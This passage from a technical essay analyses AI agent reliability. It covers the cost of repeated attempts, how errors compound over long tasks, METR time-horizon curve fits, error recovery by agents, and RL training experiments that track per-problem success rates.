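Other people's reactions can also limit the number of attempts. A website may lock an account after three wrong entries, and a customer who gets several useless replies will probably leave. An attacker faces the same limit if defenders notice failed attempts. A model with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need a success rate of 78.5% per attempt, or 36.9% if it had ten attempts.

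### What each attempt costs

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define the expected cost of one correct result as the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, and compare it with what a human expert would charge. If a run costs $0.50, the base model's fix costs $50 on average and the trained model's about $0.51. If a programmer would charge $200, both models are worth using, and training saves the owner $49.49 per fix. If a run costs $5, the base model's fix costs $500, more than the programmer's, so only the trained model is worth running. In this formula, a tenfold fall in the price of a run makes up for a tenfold lower success rate, and prices have been falling. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest expected cost of a correct answer to complex maths problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. They also found that majority voting rarely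 improved accuracy enough to pay for the extra attempts.

The total should also include the effort of checking each attempt. An automatic test suite requires almost none, but if a programmer has to spend ten minutes reading each attempt, getting a fix from the base model takes nearly 17 hours of reading on average.

Time may matter more than money. If each run takes an hour, the base model needs 100 hours on average when the runs go one after another. Running 459 at once gives a 99% chance of success within an hour, but costs about $230 at $0.50 per run. The success rate on a long task can be far below 1%, because many steps all have to go right. At a rate of one in a million, a 99% chance of success would take 4.6 million runs.

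If everything in the middle column of the table below is true, a reliability gain saves only money or time. If anything in the right-hand column is true, the gain can make a new use possible.

| | The gain saves only money or time | The gain can make something possible |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | A check exists, and it passes wrong results far less often than the model succeeds | There is no check and wrong answers tend to agree, or the check passes wrong results about as often as the model succeeds |
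| Causes of failure | Attempts at the task fail independently | Every attempt meets the same obstacle, and the training removes it |
| Effects of failure | Failed attempts leave no trace | Failed attempts do lasting harm or alert someone who can stop further ones |
| Number of attempts | The user can make about 4.6/p attempts | The user gets one attempt, or only a few |
| Cost and delay | Attempts and checks, divided by the success rate, cost less than the result is worth and finish in time | The total costs more than the result is worth, or arrives too late |

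## How errors compound over long tasks

A success rate of one in a million puts a task beyond the reach of repeated attempts, but it doesn't take a hopeless model to produce one. Twenty steps that each go right half the time are enough, if all of them have to go right. In the simplest account of a long task, there are n steps, each succeeds with the same probability p (the step reliability) whatever happened on the others, and one failed step ruins the attempt. The success rate on the whole task is then

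p^n.

| Step reliability p | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The figures on the diagonal are all between 34% and 37% because the model averages one error per attempt in each case. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, a model has to make a tenth as many errors per step.

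### The rise from 1% to 99%, step by step

Suppose the bug takes 20 steps to fix. A 1% success rate on the whole job then means each step succeeds 79.4% of the time, and a 99% success rate means each step succeeds 99.95% of the time. The error rate per step falls from 20.6% to 0.05%, a factor of about 400.

These numbers support both sides of the disagreement. The base model already got four in five steps right, which favours calling the gain elicitation. But cutting errors 400-fold means halving them almost nine times, which is hard to call a small adjustment.

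The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly even when the error rate per step falls steadily. Suppose the first version of a model gets half of its steps right, and each new version halves the error rate per step. On the 20-step task, the versions succeed about one time in a million, then 0.3%, 7%, 28%, 53% and 73% of the time. Someone who tests each version ten times will almost certainly see no success from the first and probably none from the second. The third has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the fourth succeeds about three times in ten. Some training experiments, covered in the next section, test this effect directly by training models on single steps and then measuring how well they complete chains of steps.

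Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a given level s. The limit is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the model's reliability on each step. If s is 50%, the limit is about 7 steps for a model with 90% step reliability, 69 for one with 99% and 693 for one with 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

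All of this assumes that the steps are equally hard. A model would also have a 1% success rate if it did 19 steps perfectly and got the remaining one right 1% of the time. Training would only need to fix that one step, and the improvement would look much more like gaining a missing ability. The success rate for the whole task can't distinguish this case from one where errors are spread evenly, so telling them apart requires recording where attempts fail.

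### A constant risk of failure

Real tasks rarely come with an agreed number of steps. METR's data have the time a human expert needs instead, and in May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, used it as a stand-in. Ord supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, success falls off like the radioactivity of a sample, halving each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

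success rate = 2^(−t/H).

Here t is the task's length in human time and H is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The formula is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and the result doesn't depend on whether an hour counts as one long step or six short ones.

The formula implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

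The human experts who attempted METR's tasks did not fit the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

### Curves in which the risk changes

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It lets the risk rise or fall steadily as a task gets longer. A product with hidden defects tends to fail early if it fails at all, so its risk falls with age, while a tyre's risk rises as it wears. The formula adds one number, the shape κ:

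success rate = 2^(−(t/H)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's constant risk. The risk per minute falls with task length if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which means the risk per minute falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. For humans, κ was about 0.37. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, that gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, in line with what the human experts achieved.

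In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant rate. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord also noted that, compared with the constant-risk curve, a falling risk means more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones, so the 99% horizon is probably shorter than the earlier model implied.

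METR itself uses a log-logistic curve. In this curve, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. METR gave the formula in a research note of March 2026, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where b is a slope fitted separately for each model. The length at which a model succeeds with probability p, now meaning the success rate on the whole task, is H × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). With a slope of 1, the odds of failure double when the length doubles, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

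### The uncertain 99% horizon

The three curves lead to very different conclusions about high reliability, as the table below shows for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 80% | 20% | 36 seconds |

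The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree at one hour and at four hours, and differ by only six percentage points at 15 minutes. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twelfth as long as the log-logistic's, and about a twentieth as long when both curves are fitted to METR's data. The log-logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before any data were considered. Ord mainly concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR tested about a dozen curves by predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did similarly well, and the best was a log-logistic with a single slope shared by all models.

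Settling this would take many easy tasks, because the curves disagree on those. On one-minute tasks, the Weibull curve in the table gives 94% success and the log-logistic 98%. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Its whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

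Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and these failures affect the estimates for longer tasks too. METR's March note reports that changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowers the model's estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change can only improve its record. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted log-logistic curve flatter everywhere. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubles. The note also tries a curve with a ceiling, on which an agent fails at least 0.5% of the time however short the task. For the imaginary agent, such a ceiling would halve the log-logistic estimate of the 99% horizon, to 18 seconds, and there would be no 99.9% horizon.

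Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated 80% horizon was 21 minutes on a task of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes on a task drawn at random, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their method already comes close to the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that most of the gap came from tasks whose human completion times were only estimates.

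### Whether the risk falls within a task

Ord and Hamilton take a κ below 1 to mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. But METR's data don't track agents during a task. They record only whether each attempt succeeded, and the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones.

Another explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. At one hour, the agent succeeds on 45% of tasks. A single constant risk would then predict 20% at two hours, but the mixture gives 36%. The average risk falls because nearly all the successes by then come from the easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in the 2025 essay, and noted that human results may have the same problem, since they pool people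 of different ability.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, could produce exactly any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. Such curves are also compatible with a risk that rises within every task. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant risk within each task on tasks of varying difficulty, fitted a Weibull curve to the results, and got a κ of 0.53, which is below the value of about 0.6 that Ord found persuasive.

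The time a task takes a person may also be an uneven measure of how much can go wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used AI systems' successes and failures on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily with time outside that range. If each extra minute of work added a chance of failure, a 30-minute task should be much harder than a 3-minute one. Some tasks probably take people a long time because there is a lot to read or type, which slows an agent much less.

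Errors in the recorded task lengths can produce the same appearance. Many of METR's longest tasks have no successful human attempt to time, so a researcher estimates their length. By METR's analysis, 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are likely to be too long. If a task marked as 16 hours really takes six, an agent that completes it will seem better at long tasks than it is. When METR capped all lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

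### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula p^n also assumes that any error is fatal and that one error doesn't make another more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions on 2,518 agent runs across software, computer-use and science tasks, using labels that human annotators had checked. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so many errors are not fatal. Where the annotators had labelled every step, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

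When errors come in clusters, applying p^n to an agent's average step reliability underestimates its chance of finishing a task without error. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are wrong, and a step is 12 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. About 51% of 20-step runs would then contain no error, compared with 36% if errors were independent.

Repairing errors can improve an agent's success rate as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is e × (1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of its steps right the first time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time if it repairs no errors, 82% if it repairs 80% of them, and 99% if it repairs 99%. Training could therefore raise the bug-fixing model's success rate from 1% to 99% without making its first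 try at each step nearly perfect. A repair is in effect a second attempt at one step, so, as with repeating a whole task, something has to reveal the error and its effects have to be reversible.

Coding agents often meet these conditions because programs produce error messages and tests fail. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents had recovered from at least one error. Of the successful runs, 92% responded to an error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs that did so before recovery became impossible. Rahman and colleagues report that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered through feedback from the environment. Agents that operate computers more often noticed a mistake but failed to recover.

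An agent that notices an error may still fail to repair the damage. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six computer-use agents by having each take over work that one of its own earlier errors had damaged. Agents that recognised the problem finished the task 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for those that didn't. Many identified the error but left its consequences in place. Partial repair may also help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, since an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely.

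If an agent repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task, its risk of failure is lower but constant. For the risk to fall as the task goes on, the agent has to get better at repairing errors. There is some evidence of this in *When to Intervene?*, where agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as an earlier one, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. For instance, an agent that has already dealt with a missing file may know what to do about the next one.

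Other evidence shows the risk of error at each step rising as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% reliability per step, more than half of its runs would have been free of errors until turn 68. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect record, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Past mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. One of them, GPT-5, could do more than 2,100 such additions in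 a single turn before its success rate fell below half, which would mean a reliability of about 99.97% per step if the rate were constant. Looking up a number and adding it is much easier than finding a fault in a program, though.

Later steps can also be harder in themselves. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated three kinds of error in runs of several hundred steps. As the runs went on, models made more mistakes in recognising whether they had seen a record before, but they made no counting errors and handled the current item about as well as before. The increase came from having to remember further back and from mistaking new records for ones they had already seen. At any given distance, the models' memory did not get worse.

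### Data that could separate the causes

Agents' first errors can tend to come early in a task even if the risk of error is the same at every step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. A constant risk can produce almost the same figure. If an agent has a 79.4% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, half of its failed attempts will have gone wrong by step 3, or 15% of the way through, because a run with several errors usually has one early.

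Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run of a two-hour task does. If the risk falls during a task, the matching single task is longer than two hours. If it rises, the matching task is shorter. Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no model that clearly showed a falling risk. In the older of METR's two data sets, the matching task for GPT-5 was about 1 hour 12 minutes long, and all five of the strongest models showed a rising risk. In the newer set, nine of the ten strongest did, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

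These results depend on the runs being independent and on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. A shared cause of failure would make the risk seem to rise when it doesn't. Even a real rise could mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for the task. Tests that run the same agent on the same task many times, which a later section covers, measure the decay in success more directly.

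Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths. An evaluator could take an eight-hour task, set checks after one, two and four hours of human-equivalent work, and run an agent on it 50 times. If the share of surviving runs that fail per hour goes down, the risk is falling for that agent on that task, and differences between easy and hard tasks can't be the reason. If the share stays flat within each task and falls only when the evaluator pools many tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks explains the decline.

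Two further tests would show why the risk changes. The evaluator could start some runs at the four-hour mark from a correct, clean state and compare them with runs that got there on their own. If the fresh runs do better on the second half, something in the agent's history is hurting it, as in Sinha and colleagues' test with planted errors. If both do equally badly, the second half is probably harder. The evaluator could also plant the same mistake early in some runs and late in others, then count how often the agent finds and repairs it. An agent that gets better at repair as it works should fix more of the late mistakes, provided they are no easier to spot.

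## Training experiments that track success rates problem by problem

The arithmetic of long tasks starts from a model's success rate on each step. Training changes that rate, and researchers can measure the change by running the same problems many times before and after RL and comparing the results for each problem. These experiments are directly relevant to the bug-fixing model because they show what kind of problem a model gets better at with training.

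### How training makes a rare success common

Most of the experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath. It follows the group-by-group procedure from the first section and gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. Training makes each token more or less probable in proportion to its attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

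Learning starts slowly when the success rate is 1%, because few groups contain a success. If the model could adjust its odds on one problem without affecting any other, the push towards success, averaged over many groups, would be proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.0099 at a 1% success rate and 0.25 at 50%, so training would push about 25 times as hard on a problem that the model already solves half the time.

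With a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the base model, ideal training would multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate from 1% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 9,801, as the first section calculated. On a logarithmic scale, 50% is the halfway point, because the odds grow 99-fold between 1% and 50% and 99-fold again between 50% and 99%. The first quarter of the increase takes the model only from 1% to about 9%, a change that a user making single attempts would hardly notice.

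Such training would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. A penalty weak enough to raise the success rate on one problem from 1% to 99% would raise it on another from one in a million to about 1%, and on a third from 10% to 99.9%. No problem would get worse, so pass@k would rise for every k, but experiments on real models have had different results.

### Why the base model can catch up

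Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known comparison of base and RL-trained models in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. As Yang (2026) summarises it in *What Outcome RL Buys*, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds of attempts per problem. The problems that a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. On two sets of maths problems, with up to 1,024 attempts each, the problems that only the trained model solved made up between 0% and 1% of the total. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, credit the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper with an earlier version of the finding, that RL raised accuracy without widening the range of problems solved.

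Researchers call this pattern sharpening because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already gives. The curves cross because a benchmark average combines problems whose success rates move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems in 50% of its attempts and the other 40 in 1%. RL then raises the first group's success rate to 95% and lowers the second's to 0.1%.

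| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 62.9% | 60.3% |
| 256 | 96.9% | 69.0% |

Kim and colleagues looked for this split in real data by sampling 256 answers to each of 500 test questions from a small maths model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, before and after training it. Of the 78 questions that the base model answered correctly 65 to 128 times, 83.3% rose above 128 after training, and only one fell below 65. Of the questions it answered correctly one to four times, 61.1% stayed in that range and 16.7% fell to zero.

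Their explanation starts with the groups in which every attempt fails. If the model answers a question correctly once in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 3% of the time, so almost every update comes from easier questions. All updates change the same parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), so one that helps with easy questions can make correct answers to hard ones even rarer.

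The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a question's success rate stayed at one in 256, a new set of 256 answers would contain no successes 37% of the time. The average for rates of one to four in 256 is 14%, close to the 16.7% that Kim and colleagues found. Their percentages are also consistent with a band of just 18 questions, of which three would have fallen to zero.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the missing gains on questions the model rarely answered correctly. On the training questions, the band from 65 to 128 gained 36.6 percentage points, a roughly fivefold increase in the odds of success. The same increase in odds would have raised a 1% success rate to about 4.5%, a gain of 3.5 points, but the lowest non-zero band gained only 0.6 points. Success rates rose more on questions the model already answered correctly fairly often, much as we would expect from the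 p × (1 − p) calculation.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A single-attempt score also depends on the token budget, because a run that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. Yang took this into account when comparing 20 released models with their pre-RL versions. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the pre-RL versions all reasoned at length before answering. Each model made eight attempts at each problem in sets of physics and maths problems.

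Yang splits each gain into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the tokens run out, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often among finished attempts. *Reach* is the gain on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. A model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, so Yang subtracts the base model's score on the problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

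At token budgets of 4,000 and 8,000, finishing within the budget accounted for 82% of the change. Most of that gap closed when the base models got more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token budget, the trained models scored 68%, while the base models scored 44% with that budget and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with budgets at which their base models already finished at least 93% of attempts. On average, their physics scores rose by 3.2 percentage points from improved reliability and 0.2 points from finishing more attempts. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

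By these definitions, the bug-fixing model's gain would usually count as reach, because a base model with a 1% success rate fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. A low figure for reach therefore means that rises from around 1% to 99% were rare among these models, whether one calls them elicitation or creation. The 2.1-point figure comes from a set of 276 competition problems and is equivalent to about six of them going from never solved to always solved.

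Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Yang gave the base model more attempts at 121 of them, and it solved 87 within 56 more attempts. On another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when Yang generated new answers, and on nine, the answers differed only in form. The last three showed a real difference between the models. Yang read the other 23 cases without drawing more samples and found a real difference in two.

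Yang compared the base and trained models' solutions to a sample of 40 problems that the base model got right in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model got right more often. In 12 of them, the solutions differed only in answer form or grading. In 26 of the other 28, a language model that read the solutions identified one step that decided the result, and each of those steps also appeared somewhere in the base model's own attempts. In 17 of those 26, the base model's failed attempts contained the right step but did not carry it through.

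The definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved but on which it left some attempts unfinished. Yang counts gains on these problems as finishing or reliability. They account for between a tenth and a third of the gains, and even with 64,000 tokens the base models solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points. It had trained for 3,000 steps, far longer than most published experiments, so the low figures for reach may be less applicable to very long training.

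Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a smaller test on school-level maths problems. They found 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that the trained model got right. When the base model was sampled 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, so these were not rare successes. With a 1% success rate on each problem, it would have solved only about 14 of them in 64 attempts each. The result shows that a single deterministic run can be misleading, but it is little evidence about problems the base model solves only 1% of the time.

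A verifier that requires a particular answer format can also make a model look less able than it is. In another experiment, Du and colleagues identified patterns in a model's internal activity that RL had strengthened, and added them to the base model. Its score under strict grading rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% of the model trained with RL. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Training for 2,000 more steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues count as a modest gain in reasoning.

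All of this favours the view that RL mostly selects among things the base model already does. If so, training the base model to imitate its own successful attempts should work about as well as RL, a comparison Li and Liu recommend. Kim and colleagues tried it, using up to eight of the base model's correct answers to each training question. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% after RL. Training the base model on the RL model's answers instead raised accuracy to 74.2%.

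They conclude that RL produced better answers than any the base model gave before. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they selected answers only once, while RL does so hundreds of times, each time starting from a slightly improved model. RL also learns from failures, which imitation doesn't use. But the experiment shows that a base model's correct answers can be poor training data, perhaps because the model reached some of them by luck.

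### What zero successes can and cannot show

Several of these studies sort problems by whether the base model ever succeeded, so their conclusions depend on how many attempts it made.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 16 | 17% | 85% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% |
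| 256 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

Even the last row doesn't show that a model cannot solve a problem, and it applies only to one prompt, temperature, token budget and verifier.

Studying only the problems with zero successes also creates a selection effect, because these include problems the model failed by bad luck as well as hard ones. The model will solve some of them in a second sample even without training, so comparing the first sample with the trained model's results overstates the effect of training. Researchers can address this by drawing a second sample from the base model too, or by running the comparison in both directions as Yang did. With extra attempts, the trained models solved 23% of the problems that their base models had failed eight times, and the base models solved 27% of the problems that the trained models had failed eight times.

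If a model goes from solving a problem in none of 128 attempts to solving it in 77 of 128, its success rate has almost certainly grown more than 20-fold, even though the exact starting rate is unknown.

### Chains of steps and search agents

RL looks more creative in experiments where success depends on many steps. Wang and colleagues designed theirs so that the model could not have memorised the answers. They invented four systems of rules, including one for combining the settings of an Enigma machine and one for the moves of a Rubik's cube. In another, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, so moving forward by "ad" (3) and then back by "ef" (33) is the same as moving back by "ec" (30).

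The researchers trained models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on 12,800 single operations. They then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row, which the training had not included. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight after training, the threshold that Wang and colleagues use for a solvable problem. The average success rate on those newly solvable problems was 60%.

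If all steps are equally reliable, a 60% success rate on a chain of five requires each step to succeed about 90% of the time. The measured success rates on chains followed the product of the rates on their steps (p^n for n steps with success rate p), with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. RL therefore made long chains succeed without needing to sample a successful one. It reinforced single operations, which succeeded much more often, and the higher success rate on each step raised the rate for the whole chain.

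This is the best controlled evidence that a success rate can go from about zero to more than half on a kind of problem that the training never included. It doesn't settle whether the result is a new capability, because the models already had some ability at the individual steps. The average reward also started near zero even on single operations, so some of the models may have had to learn the rules or the answer format first. Nearly four in five of the never-solved problems did not reach the threshold, and the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well before.

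Databricks AI Research's *KARL* (2026) tested agents that search large collections of documents. The researchers trained one version of the model GLM 4.5 Air to write biomedical reports from many sources, and a grader scored each report by how many of the expected points it covered. After three rounds of training, a single attempt scored as well as the base model's best of eight, and the best of two attempts beat the base model's best of sixteen.

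The gap is large, and it appears at every k they tested. But the measure is an average quality score, so it doesn't show that the trained model solved problems that were impossible before. The comparison also stops at sixteen attempts, while the base models that Yue and colleagues studied needed hundreds to catch up.

*KARL* also reports results on questions that ask for one person or thing meeting several conditions. Of the training questions that the base model failed in all sixteen attempts, the model solved 37.2% at least once in sixteen attempts after a round of RL. The team had removed those questions from the training data, so the model hadn't learned their answers. The team considers this direct evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities. But some of these successes may be due to chance. As the table above shows, a question with a 5% success rate fails sixteen times in a row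 44% of the time, and it would then show a success in the next sixteen attempts 56% of the time without any training. The team doesn't report a second sample from the base model. It does report that none of the questions the base model always solved became unsolvable, which is some evidence against a loss of old skills.

Some of the improvement is probably what Yang would call finishing. The base model often used all 200 of its steps on the search questions without settling on an answer. After a round of training, the median run length fell from 50 steps to 20.

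The agent also has to summarise its own history when that history gets too long. When the trained model wrote only the summaries and the base model did the searching, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. When the trained model did only the searching, accuracy rose to just 46%, and when it did both, accuracy reached 57%. An agent writes many summaries during a long search, and each one can lose something it needs later, so better summaries may affect the whole chain of steps, much as better single operations did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

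### What decides whether a rare success takes hold

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled how rare a success was. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In each game a tool, such as a key for a locked chest, normally works 80% of the time. Occasionally the rule has changed and only another tool works, so after two failures with the key it is better to switch. The researchers edited the games to make early switching as common or as rare as they liked, then tested whether RL picked it up.

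When the switch appeared in one decision out of 23 in the games, nine of ten RL runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or more rarely, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and reduced the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

Most runs learned to switch tools on either all nine test rules or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had given the model a general habit of changing tools after failures.

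The researchers could calculate, before training, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would make the switch and win, and this number predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts, because a second success in a group adds little. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten succeeded with groups of 256.

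Most of the runs that had failed at one in 232 only needed more training. When the researchers gave them four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 succeeded, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count of successful groups. Across 910 further runs with other learning rates, model sizes and versions of GRPO, the threshold changed, but the count remained the best predictor.

Nobody has tested whether the same threshold applies to the bug-fixing model. If it does, a 1% success rate would require about 450 groups of eight, or 3,600 attempts, for an even chance, and a success rate of one in a million would require about 35 million attempts. The models in the experiment had at most 85 million parameters and played a very simple game, so the 35-group threshold may not carry over to large models. Counting successful groups should still make sense for any training method that learns nothing when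 every attempt fails.

This largely reconciles the experiments. The relevant number is how many times a model succeeds at a skill, which may be much larger than the number of times it solves any one problem. Wang and colleagues' models could practise single operations and then apply what they had learned to chains of operations. The *KARL* team kept only search questions on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, so every question gave the algorithm something to reinforce. The general skills of searching and summarising also helped with other questions.

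Hard maths and physics problems may share fewer skills. Yang trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, and its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it didn't improve on 293 other hard problems. If each problem requires its own rare insight, learning to solve one won't help much with the others, and competition for shared parameters may hurt. This is an inference from a handful of experiments that differ in models, tasks and training length, and no one has yet varied only the degree to which problems share skills.

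For the bug, a developer needs to know more than the model's 1% success rate. If the base model often fixes similar bugs, or often gets the individual steps right, training on those could raise its success rate on this bug even if no sampled attempt fixes it. If the bug is unlike anything else in the training data, the developer has to sample enough groups to catch the rare successes directly, and the success rate might fall in the meantime.

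### Keeping rare solutions alive

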